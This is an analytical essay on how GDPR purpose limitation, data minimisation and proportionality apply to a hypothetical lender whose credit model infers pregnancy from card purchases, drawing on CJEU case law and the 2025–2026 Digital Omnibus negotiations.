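| Consequences | No sign of harm from the tests | 60 more refusals among flagged applicants, 55 of them people who would have repaid |
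| Safeguards | No sign that any were missing | None, although the reduced model shows that a filter is possible |

The first factor partly supports the lender, since fraud checks, income checks and scoring are all part of the same decision. The other four factors count against the lender. The full model is therefore incompatible with the purpose stated on the form, and most competent assessors would probably agree.

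The reduced model is a closer case. Leaving out pharmacies and baby goods helps it on the third and fifth factors. The invented figures do not include how many flagged applicants it refuses, and the assessor would need that number to judge the consequences. Applicants would still be surprised to learn that their restaurant bills counted. The GDPR does not specify how much weight each factor has or how many a controller must satisfy, so two careful assessors could disagree. The lender could avoid the dispute by telling future applicants plainly that it will score their purchases. It would then be collecting the data for that purpose, and the compatibility test would not apply.

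That remedy is also the test's main weakness. If the form had read "to assess your application", scoring would have been the original purpose. Controllers write their own purposes, and a broad one permits more. The law addresses this by requiring that a purpose be specified. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the Article 29 Working Party gave "marketing purposes" and "improving users' experience" as examples of phrases that are usually too vague. "To assess your application" is more precise, but an applicant would not learn from it that a purchase of folic acid could count against her. An assessor can reasonably ask whether someone reading the stated purpose could have predicted the inference. If not, the lender fails, because it has either specified its purpose too loosely or departed from it.

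Even if the inference passes the test, the lender would still have to meet other requirements, such as minimising the data it uses and, if it relies on a legitimate interest, weighing that interest against the applicant's.

The lender uses card data a second time when it trains the model on past borrowers' statements. Those borrowers supplied the statements to get their own loans, and the lender now uses them to judge other applicants. The GDPR treats further processing for research or statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if the controller provides safeguards. A lender could not rely on this rule by describing training as statistics, because the GDPR's preamble says that statistical purposes exclude using the results for decisions about particular people, and a credit model is built for those decisions.

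The five factors are poorly suited to assessing training. The fourth covers consequences for the people whose data the controller processes, but training hardly affects a past borrower who has repaid her loan. It mainly affects future applicants, whose data are not in the training set. An assessor who applied the test to training alone could find it compatible without ever considering the applicants who will be refused because of the model.

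### Attaching a purpose to a trained model

Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier (2024) address this gap in *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models*. They discuss a model that medical researchers train on patients' data to recognise psychiatric conditions from voice recordings. The patients agreed to the research, and their records were well protected. An insurer or employer then obtains the finished model and runs it on applicants. If the model no longer contains information about identifiable patients, the GDPR does not regulate the handover. It applies again only when the insurer or employer feeds in an applicant's voice.

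Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that purpose limits should apply to the model itself. Developers would have to specify a model's purpose before training it. The limit would still apply after the model was transferred to someone else, even if the model contained no personal data. The insurer's use would then be unlawful because the researchers trained the model for medicine, regardless of what the applicants had agreed to.

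In this example, existing law already restricts the insurer, which needs a lawful purpose of its own and would be inferring health data, which Article 9 prohibits without an exception. But the proposal would also limit the model itself, so a regulator could act against the handover before anyone had lost a job or paid a higher premium. This matters because models are easy to copy, and under present law each misuse comes to light only if an applicant or a regulator notices it. The limit would also cover inferences that Article 9 does not, such as a prediction of how soon an employee will resign.

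The GDPR already applies to some models. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly from the model or by querying it, is insignificant. Storing or sharing a model that doesn't meet this condition counts as processing personal data, so purpose limitation applies to it.

Developers can easily state the purpose of a model that detects one illness. This is harder for general models, such as those behind chatbots, because their developers do not know what people will use them for. If the stated purpose is "to answer questions and produce text", every use of the chatbot is compatible with it, including guessing a user's income.

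The French data protection authority, the CNIL, suggests in its guidance on developing AI that a developer who cannot yet name a system's final uses should instead describe the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities. "Developing a generative AI model" is too vague, but a description of a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and correct text may be enough. An assessor can then check the system against that list, and a developer who later added face recognition would have departed from it. But a list of capabilities doesn't explain why a controller uses the data, which is what purpose limitation concerns. For example, summarising a stranger's medical history is intrusive, although summarising a recipe is harmless.

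Most inferences are better tested against the purpose of each use of the model. Suppose the lender uses a general model to pick out regular outgoings from card statements. The model itself has no particular purpose, so the assessor can compare its output with the purpose of the lender's use. A list of rents and subscriptions stays within that purpose. A remark that the applicant appears to be expecting a baby goes beyond it, even though nobody asked for the remark. The lender is responsible because it decided to use the model and decided what to do with the output.

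This approach doesn't cover whether the developer could use people's data to train the general model, since the training data may come from millions of web pages that people wrote for other reasons. That question is now before the EU legislature.

### The proposed amendment of the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data so that, as White describes it in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily count as personal merely because they could be used to identify someone. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*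 also describes a new exception, for developing and operating AI, to the prohibition on processing special category data.

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, changed its position on Article 88c. Its draft of April 2026 rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June the Council's presidency, which rotates among the member states, still wanted to mention AI only in a recital, one of the explanatory passages in an EU law's preamble. Its note to delegations, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), argued that the proposed safeguards largely repeated existing duties, and that an article about AI might look like a special regime and so prejudge how companies should weigh their interests against people's rights in individual cases. Critics wanted more than a recital, and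 Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that what remained of the reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance.

On 21 October 2026 the Council adopted a negotiating position that puts the AI rule back into an article, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out its terms:

- A company may develop and operate AI systems and models with personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. It must still weigh that interest against the interests of the people concerned.
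- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.
- Special category data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.
- The definition of personal data stays as it is. A new Article 25a provides, however, that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them.

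noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects strongly. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the rule as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that processing data in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, even if people wrote the messages decades ago or were never customers of an AI company. It adds that the promised safeguards only refer to duties that already apply, and that the change would mainly benefit large American companies, which hold the most data.

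If Cornelißen's account is right, the word "automatically" is too strong, because a legitimate interest still fails when the person's rights outweigh it. noyb's underlying worry is better founded, because a company that could cite a legal article about AI would start any dispute from a stronger position. The Council's own presidency had warned in June that such an article might prejudge the weighing of interests against rights. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the same point more cautiously in *The Digital Omnibus*, which warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable.

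As Cornelißen reports it, the rule would also leave part of purpose limitation unchanged. Legitimate interest is a legal ground, and the compatibility of a new purpose is a separate requirement. A bank that wanted to train a model on old card statements could use Article 88bis as its legal ground but would still have to explain how training related to its original purpose for collecting them. However, the June compromise included a common definition of scientific research and would have made further processing for research compatible without additional conditions. If the final law defines research broadly, companies will have a reason to describe model training as research.

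For the invented lender, the exception for special category data would change little. It is meant for sensitive details that end up in training data by accident, such as a diagnosis in a web page. A lender that found pharmacy purchases in its training data would have to delete them if it could, which would bring it close to the reduced model. The exception would not permit a model to infer pregnancies and refuse loans on that basis. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft from May that kept the exception from covering data collected through prompts, which might have preserved some protection for chatbot users.

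None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl expects this in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have since been paused by a dispute within its largest group, the European People's Party.

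## Testing whether the decision needs the information

The hypothetical lender may be using more information than a loan decision needs, even if it tells applicants that it will score their card purchases. The GDPR's data minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. To apply this rule, an assessor must decide what "relevant" means, because the word has at least three senses and information can be relevant in one but not the others.

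### Three senses of relevance

On the weak reading of relevance, called predictive relevance, information is relevant if it improves a prediction. Nissenbaum's example is purchases of premium birdseed, which may help a lender predict whether customers will repay. But nobody thinks the birdseed makes people repay, so a lender would not reduce its losses by giving it to customers.

Information is causally relevant if it concerns something that helps cause the outcome. Losing a job can make people miss loan payments, but knowing about the job loss may not improve a lender's prediction if the lender already has the applicant's current income, which has fallen for the same reason. Past records can also hide a cause. If a lender has always refused people with heavy debts, debt will hardly predict default among the customers it accepted, because they all had small debts.

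Normative relevance, the strong reading, requires information to be the kind of reason the decision ought to be based on. A court sentencing a thief should consider how much he stole, even if the amount has no bearing on whether he will steal again. Pregnancy may predict missed loan payments, and may help cause them when parental leave cuts a household's income, but a lender still should not refuse a loan because of it.

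These senses require different evidence, and no experiment can establish normative relevance. An assessor can check predictive relevance by running a model with and without the information. Causal relevance requires evidence about what happens when only the suspected cause changes, which a lender's records seldom provide.

### What people count as a fair reason

Surveys give some evidence about which information people think a decision may rest on. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 Americans about the use of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, in bail decisions. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that go into the software, from the current charge to school grades. They also rated how far each kind had eight properties that might explain their verdict.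 The researchers then estimated how much each extra point on a property's seven-point scale multiplied the odds that a respondent would call the use fair.

| Property of the information | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Can cause the defendant to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliably assessed | 1.27 |
| Within the person's control | 1.18 |
| Private | 0.95 |
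| Can create a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (no clear effect) |
| Can result from belonging to such a group | 1.03 (no clear effect) |

If a respondent had a 50% chance of calling a use fair, one more point for relevance would raise that chance to 71%. Whether people considered the information private made little difference by comparison.

Respondents were asked only whether the information was "relevant for making this decision", so they could have taken "relevant" to mean either that the information predicts misconduct or that it is proper for a judge to consider it. Someone who thinks that school grades have no place in a bail hearing will call them both irrelevant and unfair. Those two answers record much the same opinion twice, which would inflate the figure of 2.47.

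A single formula predicted with about 87% accuracy whether a respondent would call a use fair, based on her eight ratings, so people seemed to weigh the properties in similar ways. They disagreed much more about which properties a piece of information had, especially when the property involved cause and effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that better data could settle some of these causal questions and so bring people's verdicts closer together. Two assessors who disagree about card purchases could first ask whether they disagree about what is fair in lending or only about why people default.

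### What "necessary" means in law

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) treat Article 5(1)(c) as three separate requirements. Data are adequate if there are enough of them for the purpose, which can mean collecting more. For example, the lender could correct some of its mistaken pregnancy flags by asking applicants whom they were shopping for, but it would then know more about its applicants and their sisters. Data are relevant if they have some bearing on the purpose. A shop that recommends products is unlikely to need a customer's date of birth. Data are limited to what is necessary if the controller could not get similarly robust results with less.

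Hoofnagle and colleagues note that the rule also stops controllers from stockpiling personal data in case a use for them turns up later, and that this in effect rejects many business models built on big data. The lender therefore could not keep itemised statements just because they might be useful for a later model.

The CJEU explained the standard of necessity in *Mousse* (2025, case C-394/23). The French railway company SNCF Connect required online ticket buyers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because companies customarily address their customers by these titles. Mousse went to court, and the French Council of State referred the case to the CJEU.

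The CJEU described data minimisation as an expression of the principle of proportionality. Processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights. A company that relies on its contract with the customer to justify processing must meet a stricter standard, because the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, not just useful. SNCF Connect could send tickets and announce delays with a polite greeting that doesn't depend on gender. It apparently used such greetings already, and a customer who selected the wrong title could still have travelled.

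The company also argued that it needed to know customers' gender for night trains, which had carriages reserved for one gender, and for helping disabled passengers. The CJEU replied that the company could ask the people who wanted those services, so their needs did not justify asking every customer.

A lender that relied on the loan contract would probably fail the stricter standard for all card purchases, since the basic model shows that it can assess applications without them. The outcome would be less certain if it relied on a legitimate interest in avoiding losses. A neutral greeting does everything a railway needs, but the lender's reduced model catches 312 defaulters, compared with 315 for the full model. The lender could argue that the less intrusive model is therefore not "just as effective". The applicant could point to the word "reasonably" and reply that nobody should have to reveal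 their pharmacy purchases to help the lender catch three more defaulters in 10,000 applications. The judgment does not specify how large a shortfall a controller must accept.

The reasoning about night trains also suggests a less intrusive procedure. Card purchases can change the decision only for applicants whom the basic model places near the line between approval and refusal. The lender could score everyone with the basic model first, then request card statements only from applicants near that line.

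### Removing data and measuring the loss

Engineers can measure predictive relevance directly. They train a model on every category of data and record its error on people whose records they kept out of training. They then remove one category, retrain the model and compare the errors. If the error rises by no more than a limit they set in advance, the model did not need that category.

Biega and colleagues applied a version of this idea to recommender systems that predict how many stars a user will give a film. They asked how few of a user's past ratings the system could work with. Let *E*(*k*) be the error for a user when the system sees *k* of her ratings, and let λ be the largest acceptable increase in error. They defined minimisation in two ways:

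- Global minimisation finds the smallest *k* for which *E*(*k*) − *E*(all ratings) is at most λ on average across users.
- Per-user minimisation finds the smallest *k* for which *E*(*k*) − *E*(all ratings) is at most λ for every user.

In a test with about 2,500 users, researchers gave two standard algorithms only seven randomly chosen ratings from each person, withholding about 90% of the ratings available. The average error of one algorithm rose from 0.818 to 0.843 stars. The error of the other, which looks for users with similar tastes, rose from 0.915 to 1.013, about four times as much. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the algorithm, and a company with a poor one can truthfully say that it needs more. An assessor should test whether a better algorithm would need less.

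Some users had large losses that did not show in the averages. A company can remove less data if the limit has to hold for each person rather than only on average. Biega and colleagues warn that minimisation may especially harm minorities. A system can serve people with common tastes after seeing a few of their ratings, but people with unusual tastes may have to reveal more about themselves to get the same quality.

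The average losses were small partly because three middling values made up 61% of the ratings, so a cautious guess was seldom far wrong. They were also small because the system had learned from the full records of the other 70% of users, so the experiment does not show that a company could build a good recommender from sparse data. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) treats the data needed to build a model and the data needed to use it separately. The lender would have to examine both past borrowers' statements and new applicants'.

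An assessor should not assume that the largest dataset produces the most accurate model. When one algorithm saw only a user's favourite films, its error rose from 0.886 with one favourite to 0.999 with fifteen, presumably because a list of favourites gives a distorted picture of someone's taste.

### Later methods and their failings

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods that researchers have since developed or adapted. Some reduce the number of people whose records a company uses. Others reduce the detail about each person, for instance by replacing a date of birth with an age range. The lender could use monthly spending totals instead of itemised purchases. Some recent methods also vary the data used for each person, withholding certain attributes for some people or using further attributes only while the model's prediction is still uncertain. The latter resembles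 requesting statements only from borderline applicants.

Many of these methods protect privacy only incidentally. Feature selection, a standard way of choosing a model's inputs, keeps whatever contributes most to accuracy, so it could retain a pharmacy purchase and discard a petrol receipt. It also usually requires the company to collect everything before it can find out what it didn't need. Staab and colleagues therefore distinguish minimisation before data leave the person from minimisation after a company has them. A lender might avoid this problem by testing the categories on a small group of volunteers before asking all its applicants for statements.

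Counting the remaining inputs is a poor measure of privacy, because several inputs may reveal the same thing. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) proposes making trained models comply by switching off inputs, and scores minimisation by the number still active. By that measure, a lender that dropped nine harmless purchase categories but kept folic acid would score better than one that dropped only folic acid. The paper is more helpful in explaining that auditing is hard because nobody knows in advance which inputs a model's decisions require, and a model may rely on minor ones as shortcuts.

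A better approach measures accuracy and privacy together. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, measures how well one model detects the events in each reduced version of the data and how well another infers private information from it. An assessor could do the same for the lender by checking how well a second model could still identify pregnant applicants from the purchases that remain. However, Staab and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure usefulness, privacy or fairness, or how to compare a gain in one with a loss in another.

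### The lender's three defaulters

The lender's basic model catches 60% of the defaulters, and the full model catches 63%. The reduced model, which leaves out pharmacy purchases and baby goods, catches 62.4%. Removing these pregnancy-related categories therefore lowers the share caught by 0.6 percentage points, or 3 of the 15 extra defaulters that the full model catches.

Three defaulters are too few to rule out luck. Suppose the full and reduced models gave the same result for every defaulter except three, and only the full model flagged those three. If the models were equally good, this would happen one time in eight, like three coin tosses that all come up heads. The lender would need to repeat the comparison on other years' applications before claiming that the pharmacy purchases helped.

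The result also depends on how the assessor groups the data. If buying folic acid and buying a cot identify the same three defaulters, the model can still identify all three after losing either one. An assessor who tested them separately would call each unnecessary, although the model misses three defaulters when both are removed. The lender would prefer to test all purchases as one block, because the model misses 15 defaulters without the block, which makes every item in it look necessary. The assessor should therefore test sensitive categories both singly and together, and separately from the rest.

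### Who sets the threshold

Even with a sound measurement, the verdict depends on how much accuracy the lender must be willing to give up.

| Largest acceptable loss in defaulters caught | Are the pregnancy-related purchases necessary? | Are card purchases as a whole necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 percentage points | Yes | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | No | Yes |
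| 3 percentage points | No | No |

A lender would like the limit to be zero, because it loses money on every defaulter it misses, while the intrusion affects only applicants. If it chose the limit after seeing the results, it could justify any of its models. The assessor should insist on a limit fixed beforehand, preferably by someone other than the lender.

A regulator is the obvious choice to decide how much accuracy lenders should give up. Under the European directive on consumer credit, lenders are already expected to investigate less for small loans, so a regulator could also require them to accept a larger loss of accuracy on those loans. Staab and colleagues want researchers to develop benchmarks that correspond to legal ideas such as necessity, which would give regulators figures to use. But no benchmark can settle how many defaulters a lender should accept to avoid disclosing one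 pregnancy, because that requires balancing the two harms, which goes beyond necessity.

A deeper objection is that any data that predict well will pass a test based on accuracy. Suppose adding medical records let the lender catch 400 defaulters, or 80%. Going back to the full model would lower that share by 17 percentage points, so the records would count as necessary under every limit in the table. More revealing data might therefore pass more easily. Biega and colleagues accept that their definitions may not reduce data collection at all if every item improves the system's performance. They answer that they did not intend minimisation as another definition of privacy, and they place it within the wider idea of fair and proper use of information.

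The objection is right about the measurement but not about Article 5(1)(c) as a whole. Removing data and comparing errors tests only whether the data are limited to what is necessary. Relevance is a separate requirement, and if it includes normative relevance, medical records fail it before anyone trains a model. The assessor should therefore first decide which kinds of information belong in a lending decision, then use the experiment only to decide how much of the remaining information the lender needs. The drawback is that excluding the most intrusive data depends on judgement rather than on the part of the test that assessors can repeat and check.

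### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt object that controllers now decide for themselves which data are relevant, and that the law governs the data used in an analysis much better than the conclusions drawn from it. They propose making companies openly defend their judgements about relevance.

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would apply to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and is used for an important decision such as a loan. They suggest that either condition should be enough, though they leave this open to debate. The right would cover decisions in which a person takes part as well as fully automated ones, and inferences a company bought as well as those it drew itself.

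Before using such inferences on a large scale, the controller would have to justify three things:

1. The data are an acceptable basis for the inference. The controller would have to explain why card purchases, for example, are a proper source for conclusions about creditworthiness. Any damage to privacy or reputation must be in proportion to the expected benefit, and the controller should not be the only one to judge this.
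2. The inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision. A bank might have an acceptable source for a conclusion about a customer's health and still have no business using that conclusion to set her credit limit.
3. The data and the methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The controller would have to show this with tests.

A company would also have to disclose what it intends to infer, how far it relies on stand-ins for sensitive attributes, and any connection people would find surprising, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness. The requirement would apply only to large-scale use, because companies need to experiment to produce the evidence of reliability.

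Afterwards, a person could challenge both the inference and the decision that followed from it. If a company wrongly concluded that someone owned her home, she could prove the mistake and expect a correction. Nobody could yet disprove a prediction that she would default within five years, but she could still object that the data were irrelevant, unreliable, incomplete or too invasive, and supply information that might change the prediction. The company would have to consider her objection but not change its mind, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to preserve its freedom to judge its customers.

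The proposal has a partial precedent in German law, which from 2010 required credit scoring to use scientifically sound methods and data relevant to the prediction. A lender could not base a score solely on an address and had to tell people if it used their address at all. That provision is no longer in force, but it suggests that lenders can work under such duties.

Under this right, the invented lender would have to publish a justification for scoring card purchases. It could report that the purchase data helps it catch 15 more defaulters. It would find it harder to justify refusing someone a loan for buying folic acid, and if it recorded flagged applicants as pregnant, it would have to admit that most of those labels were wrong. A refused applicant could then challenge the inference, for example by explaining that she bought the cot for her sister.

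The law may already require much of what the proposed right would. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the rules on relevance and accuracy as applying only to input data. But if a stored inference, such as a pregnancy label in a file, is itself personal data, as the CJEU's reasoning in *Nowak* suggests, it too must be relevant and limited to what the purpose needs. The proposed right would still add a duty to give reasons in advance and a way to dispute a prediction that nobody can yet show to be false.

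The word "acceptable" is a bigger problem because the proposal gives no standard for deciding which data and inferences are acceptable. Assessors can repeat a test of reliability, but two assessors may disagree about whether using card purchases is acceptable, just as they did about the values in contextual integrity. A written justification would at least give them the same claims to examine. If the lender writes that purchases show how applicants manage money, an assessor can ask how buying folic acid relates to managing money.

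Companies would object that disclosure gives away trade secrets and helps applicants game the score. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that legislators would have to balance the right against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. A lender can explain that it uses pharmacy purchases, and why, without publishing the weight it gives them. Gaming is a real risk with purchases, since an applicant can pay cash to hide them, but the risk is smaller when a lender relies on income and debts.

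The right also depends on the company knowing what it infers. The lender cannot justify a conclusion about pregnancy if no one has discovered what the quantity *h* represents. A chatbot raises a related problem because it may draw a new kind of inference in any conversation. Its developer could justify broad categories in advance, such as inferences about a user's health made to answer a medical question, but could not list every inference.

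### When collecting less conflicts with respecting norms

Nissenbaum denies that privacy means collecting less, partly because she thinks that defining it as secrecy makes it harder to defend. People often talk of trading privacy for security or convenience. If privacy meant stopping the flow of information, nearly every useful exchange would reduce it, and its defenders would always be asking others to give up something valuable. Under contextual integrity, an appropriate flow, such as a patient's account of her symptoms, involves no such trade.

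*Mousse* shows that the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. SNCF Connect and the French government argued that the CJEU should take social conventions into account, and the CNIL had accepted that using a customer's title followed established practice. An assessor at the second step of contextual integrity might agree, since French customers had long given companies their titles and expected to see them in letters. The CJEU held that customs are not taken into account when deciding what is necessary under the GDPR's provision on legitimate interests. It added that the company could in any case respect the custom of politeness by using a neutral greeting.

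Nissenbaum's third step might lead to the same result as the judgment. Some customers identify with neither title, asking for one can expose people to discrimination, and knowing a passenger's title does little to help transport her. But, as Prégent objected, the assessor may never reach that step if the practice follows the norm. Minimisation has an advantage here because it applies equally to old customs and new technology.

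In other cases contextual integrity is the stricter of the two. Without any of the remaining purchases, the lender's reduced model would miss 12 more defaulters, a loss of 2.4 percentage points. That exceeds a limit of one point, so the restaurant bills and petrol receipts together count as necessary. But if the norm in consumer lending is to look at income, debts and repayment history, those purchases still have no place in the decision, however many defaulters they help to catch.

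## Weighing the gain against the cost to people

Suppose a regulator decides that restaurant bills and petrol receipts do belong in lending, and that lenders need them to catch enough defaulters. Using them could still cost applicants more than the extra accuracy is worth. European lawyers deal with this in the last part of the proportionality test, which has three parts:

1. Suitability requires that the measure help to achieve its aim.
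2. Necessity requires that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim about as well.
3. Balance requires that the burden on people not be out of proportion to the aim.

A measure has to pass all three tests. The invented lender's full model is suitable because it catches 15 more defaulters than the basic model, and an assessor can test its necessity by removing features and measuring the loss. Neither test measures how much a refusal hurts an applicant, so the full model could pass both even if every refusal ruined the applicant.

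### Legitimate interests

Companies mostly encounter this test in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a controller to process personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest". In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which concerned Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites, the CJEU set out three conditions. The controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the person concerned must not override it.

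The CJEU then assessed the interests that the German court had listed. Network security is a legitimate interest, but the German court had to check whether Meta needed data from other websites to ensure it. Improving the product may also be legitimate, though the CJEU doubted that it could justify tracking on this scale. Helping the police is not a legitimate interest for Meta, because it has nothing to do with Meta's business.

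Personalised advertising can be a legitimate interest, and it pays for a service that is free to users. But the CJEU held that users' interests override it, because users cannot reasonably expect Meta to use their data in this way without their consent. The court added that Meta monitored a large part of what users did online, perhaps almost all of it, which could make them feel constantly watched.

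The CJEU reached this result without estimating what the advertising was worth or how much the tracking harmed anyone. It relied heavily on what users could expect, as the test of compatible purposes does.

Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) explains how the three conditions apply to AI models. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot or a fraud detector may qualify. When weighing the interest, regulators should consider the nature of the data, the context, and how likely and how severe the consequences are. Financial data may seriously affect people even though they are not special category data. Benefits to the person concerned can count in the controller's favour.

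The EDPB wants regulators to consider the people whose data trained a model separately from the people on whom a company uses it. In the lender's case, this would stop an assessor from overlooking the refused applicants, which the compatibility test allows. The EDPB also warns that people do not necessarily expect a use just because a privacy policy mentions it. The lender could avoid the compatibility test by rewriting its form, but the new wording would not be enough to pass the balancing test. Safeguards help a controller in that test only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so the lender gets no credit for dropping pharmacy purchases if data minimisation already obliges it to.

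On necessity, the EDPB quotes an older opinion that would help applicants more than the CJEU's "just as effectively" standard. In a case about a German central register that included EU citizens, Advocate General Poiares Maduro advised the CJEU that it was enough for the alternative "to perform adequately". The reduced model surely does, so on this view the full model would fail the necessity test, and there would be no need to weigh its benefits against its effects on people.

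The EDPB provides no scale for the balance itself and repeatedly tells regulators to decide case by case.

### Screening air passengers

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19) applies the whole test to a system that draws conclusions about people automatically. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send a national police unit the booking records of every passenger flying into or out of the EU, including itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Computers compare the records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review any match before the unit passes it on. The Ligue, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the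 directive was valid.

In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the system's matches found that "at least five out of six" of the people it identified had been matched wrongly. The CJEU accepted that these false positives, and the possibility of missed suspects, made the system less suitable for its aim. The court still considered it suitable because the system had also found passengers who posed a real risk, but its suitability depended essentially on the officials' review.

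The CJEU called the intrusion serious because the system continuously screens everyone who flies, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them. It then weighed that seriousness against the importance of the aim. Fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify a serious intrusion, but fighting ordinary crime can justify only a minor one. The CJEU therefore upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The crimes must have at least an indirect link with air travel. The police may compare passengers with lists of wanted people and objects, but may not search the other databases they hold. A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and only for a limited time.

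The directive calls the screening criteria "pre-determined", which according to the CJEU rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. The CJEU also warned that nobody may be able to find out why an opaque AI system reported a match. The reviewing official would then have nothing to check, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the match in court, for example by arguing that it was discriminatory.

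Suppose the criteria were a one-way ticket, a cash payment and no luggage. An official could see which of these triggered the match and look for an innocent explanation. If the system instead produced a score from weights that had changed overnight, the official could only accept or reject the score. The CJEU also required that the criteria take account of facts in a passenger's favour, and that the police review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

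### Whether the reasoning reaches private decisions

The ban on self-learning systems does not bind a lender, because it comes from an interpretation of a directive about police work. Even if it applied to lenders, it would not cover many credit models. A lender can train a model, test it and then leave it unchanged until staff approve a new version. Such a model cannot alter its own criteria without human review. The number *b* in the invented lender's model is fixed in advance in this sense, although no person chose it.

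The argument about opacity also applies to lending models, whether they change every night or never. If a loan officer does not know why a model refused someone, the officer cannot check the refusal and the applicant cannot effectively dispute it. In *Meta*, the CJEU also required a private company to choose the means that least restrict the same rights to private life and data protection. A court could therefore extend the reasoning to lenders, though that would be a new step.

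A lender could not excuse a high error rate just by citing the judgment. The CJEU tolerated the errors because the aim was to prevent terrorism and serious crime, and because an official checked every match. The invented lender only wants to avoid 15 defaults. Human review would also help it less. An official can often establish that a passenger merely shares a name with a wanted person. A loan officer could ask an applicant whether she bought the cot for her sister, but nobody can look up whether she will repay.

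### How the lender's errors fall

Of the 400 applicants the lender flags as pregnant, 280 (70%) are not. Those 280 are less than 3% of the 9,800 applicants who are not pregnant. Only 200 applicants are pregnant, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false flags than true ones. Air passenger screening has the same problem in a more extreme form, because terrorists are so rare. An assessor needs both figures, because the 70% shows how little the lender should conclude from a flag, and the 3% is the risk that an applicant who is not pregnant will be flagged.

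A wrong flag matters most to an applicant if it leads to a wrong refusal. The table covers only creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would have repaid.

| Creditworthy applicants refused | Basic model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as pregnant | 30 of 376 (8.0%) | 85 of 376 (22.6%) |
| Everyone else | 670 of 9,124 (7.3%) | 600 of 9,124 (6.6%) |
| Total | 700 of 9,500 (7.4%) | 685 of 9,500 (7.2%) |

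If the assessor adds up the wrongful refusals, the full model does better, with 685 against 700. This method lets the 70 fewer refusals among everyone else offset the 55 extra among flagged applicants, although the people who gain do not compensate the people who lose.

An assessor might therefore give extra weight to harm in the group that is worse off. Let *w* be the number of refusals elsewhere that are as bad as one refusal in the flagged group. The full model is then better for applicants only if

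55 × *w* < 70,

that is, if *w* is below about 1.27. Counting a flagged applicant's refusal as 1.3 refusals elsewhere is enough to reverse the verdict. A stricter rule considers only the worst-off group and picks the model that treats it best. Flagged applicants are the worse-off group under both models, so the basic model wins, however much the full model helps everyone else.

Both rules depend on counting people in groups. If the assessor counts individuals, the worst off are the people whom the lender wrongly refuses, and there are 15 fewer of them under the full model. The flagged applicants are also an odd group to favour, since most have only their shopping in common. The extra weight needs a separate justification. Perhaps families expecting a baby need credit more, or perhaps the law on sex discrimination gives pregnant applicants a special claim.

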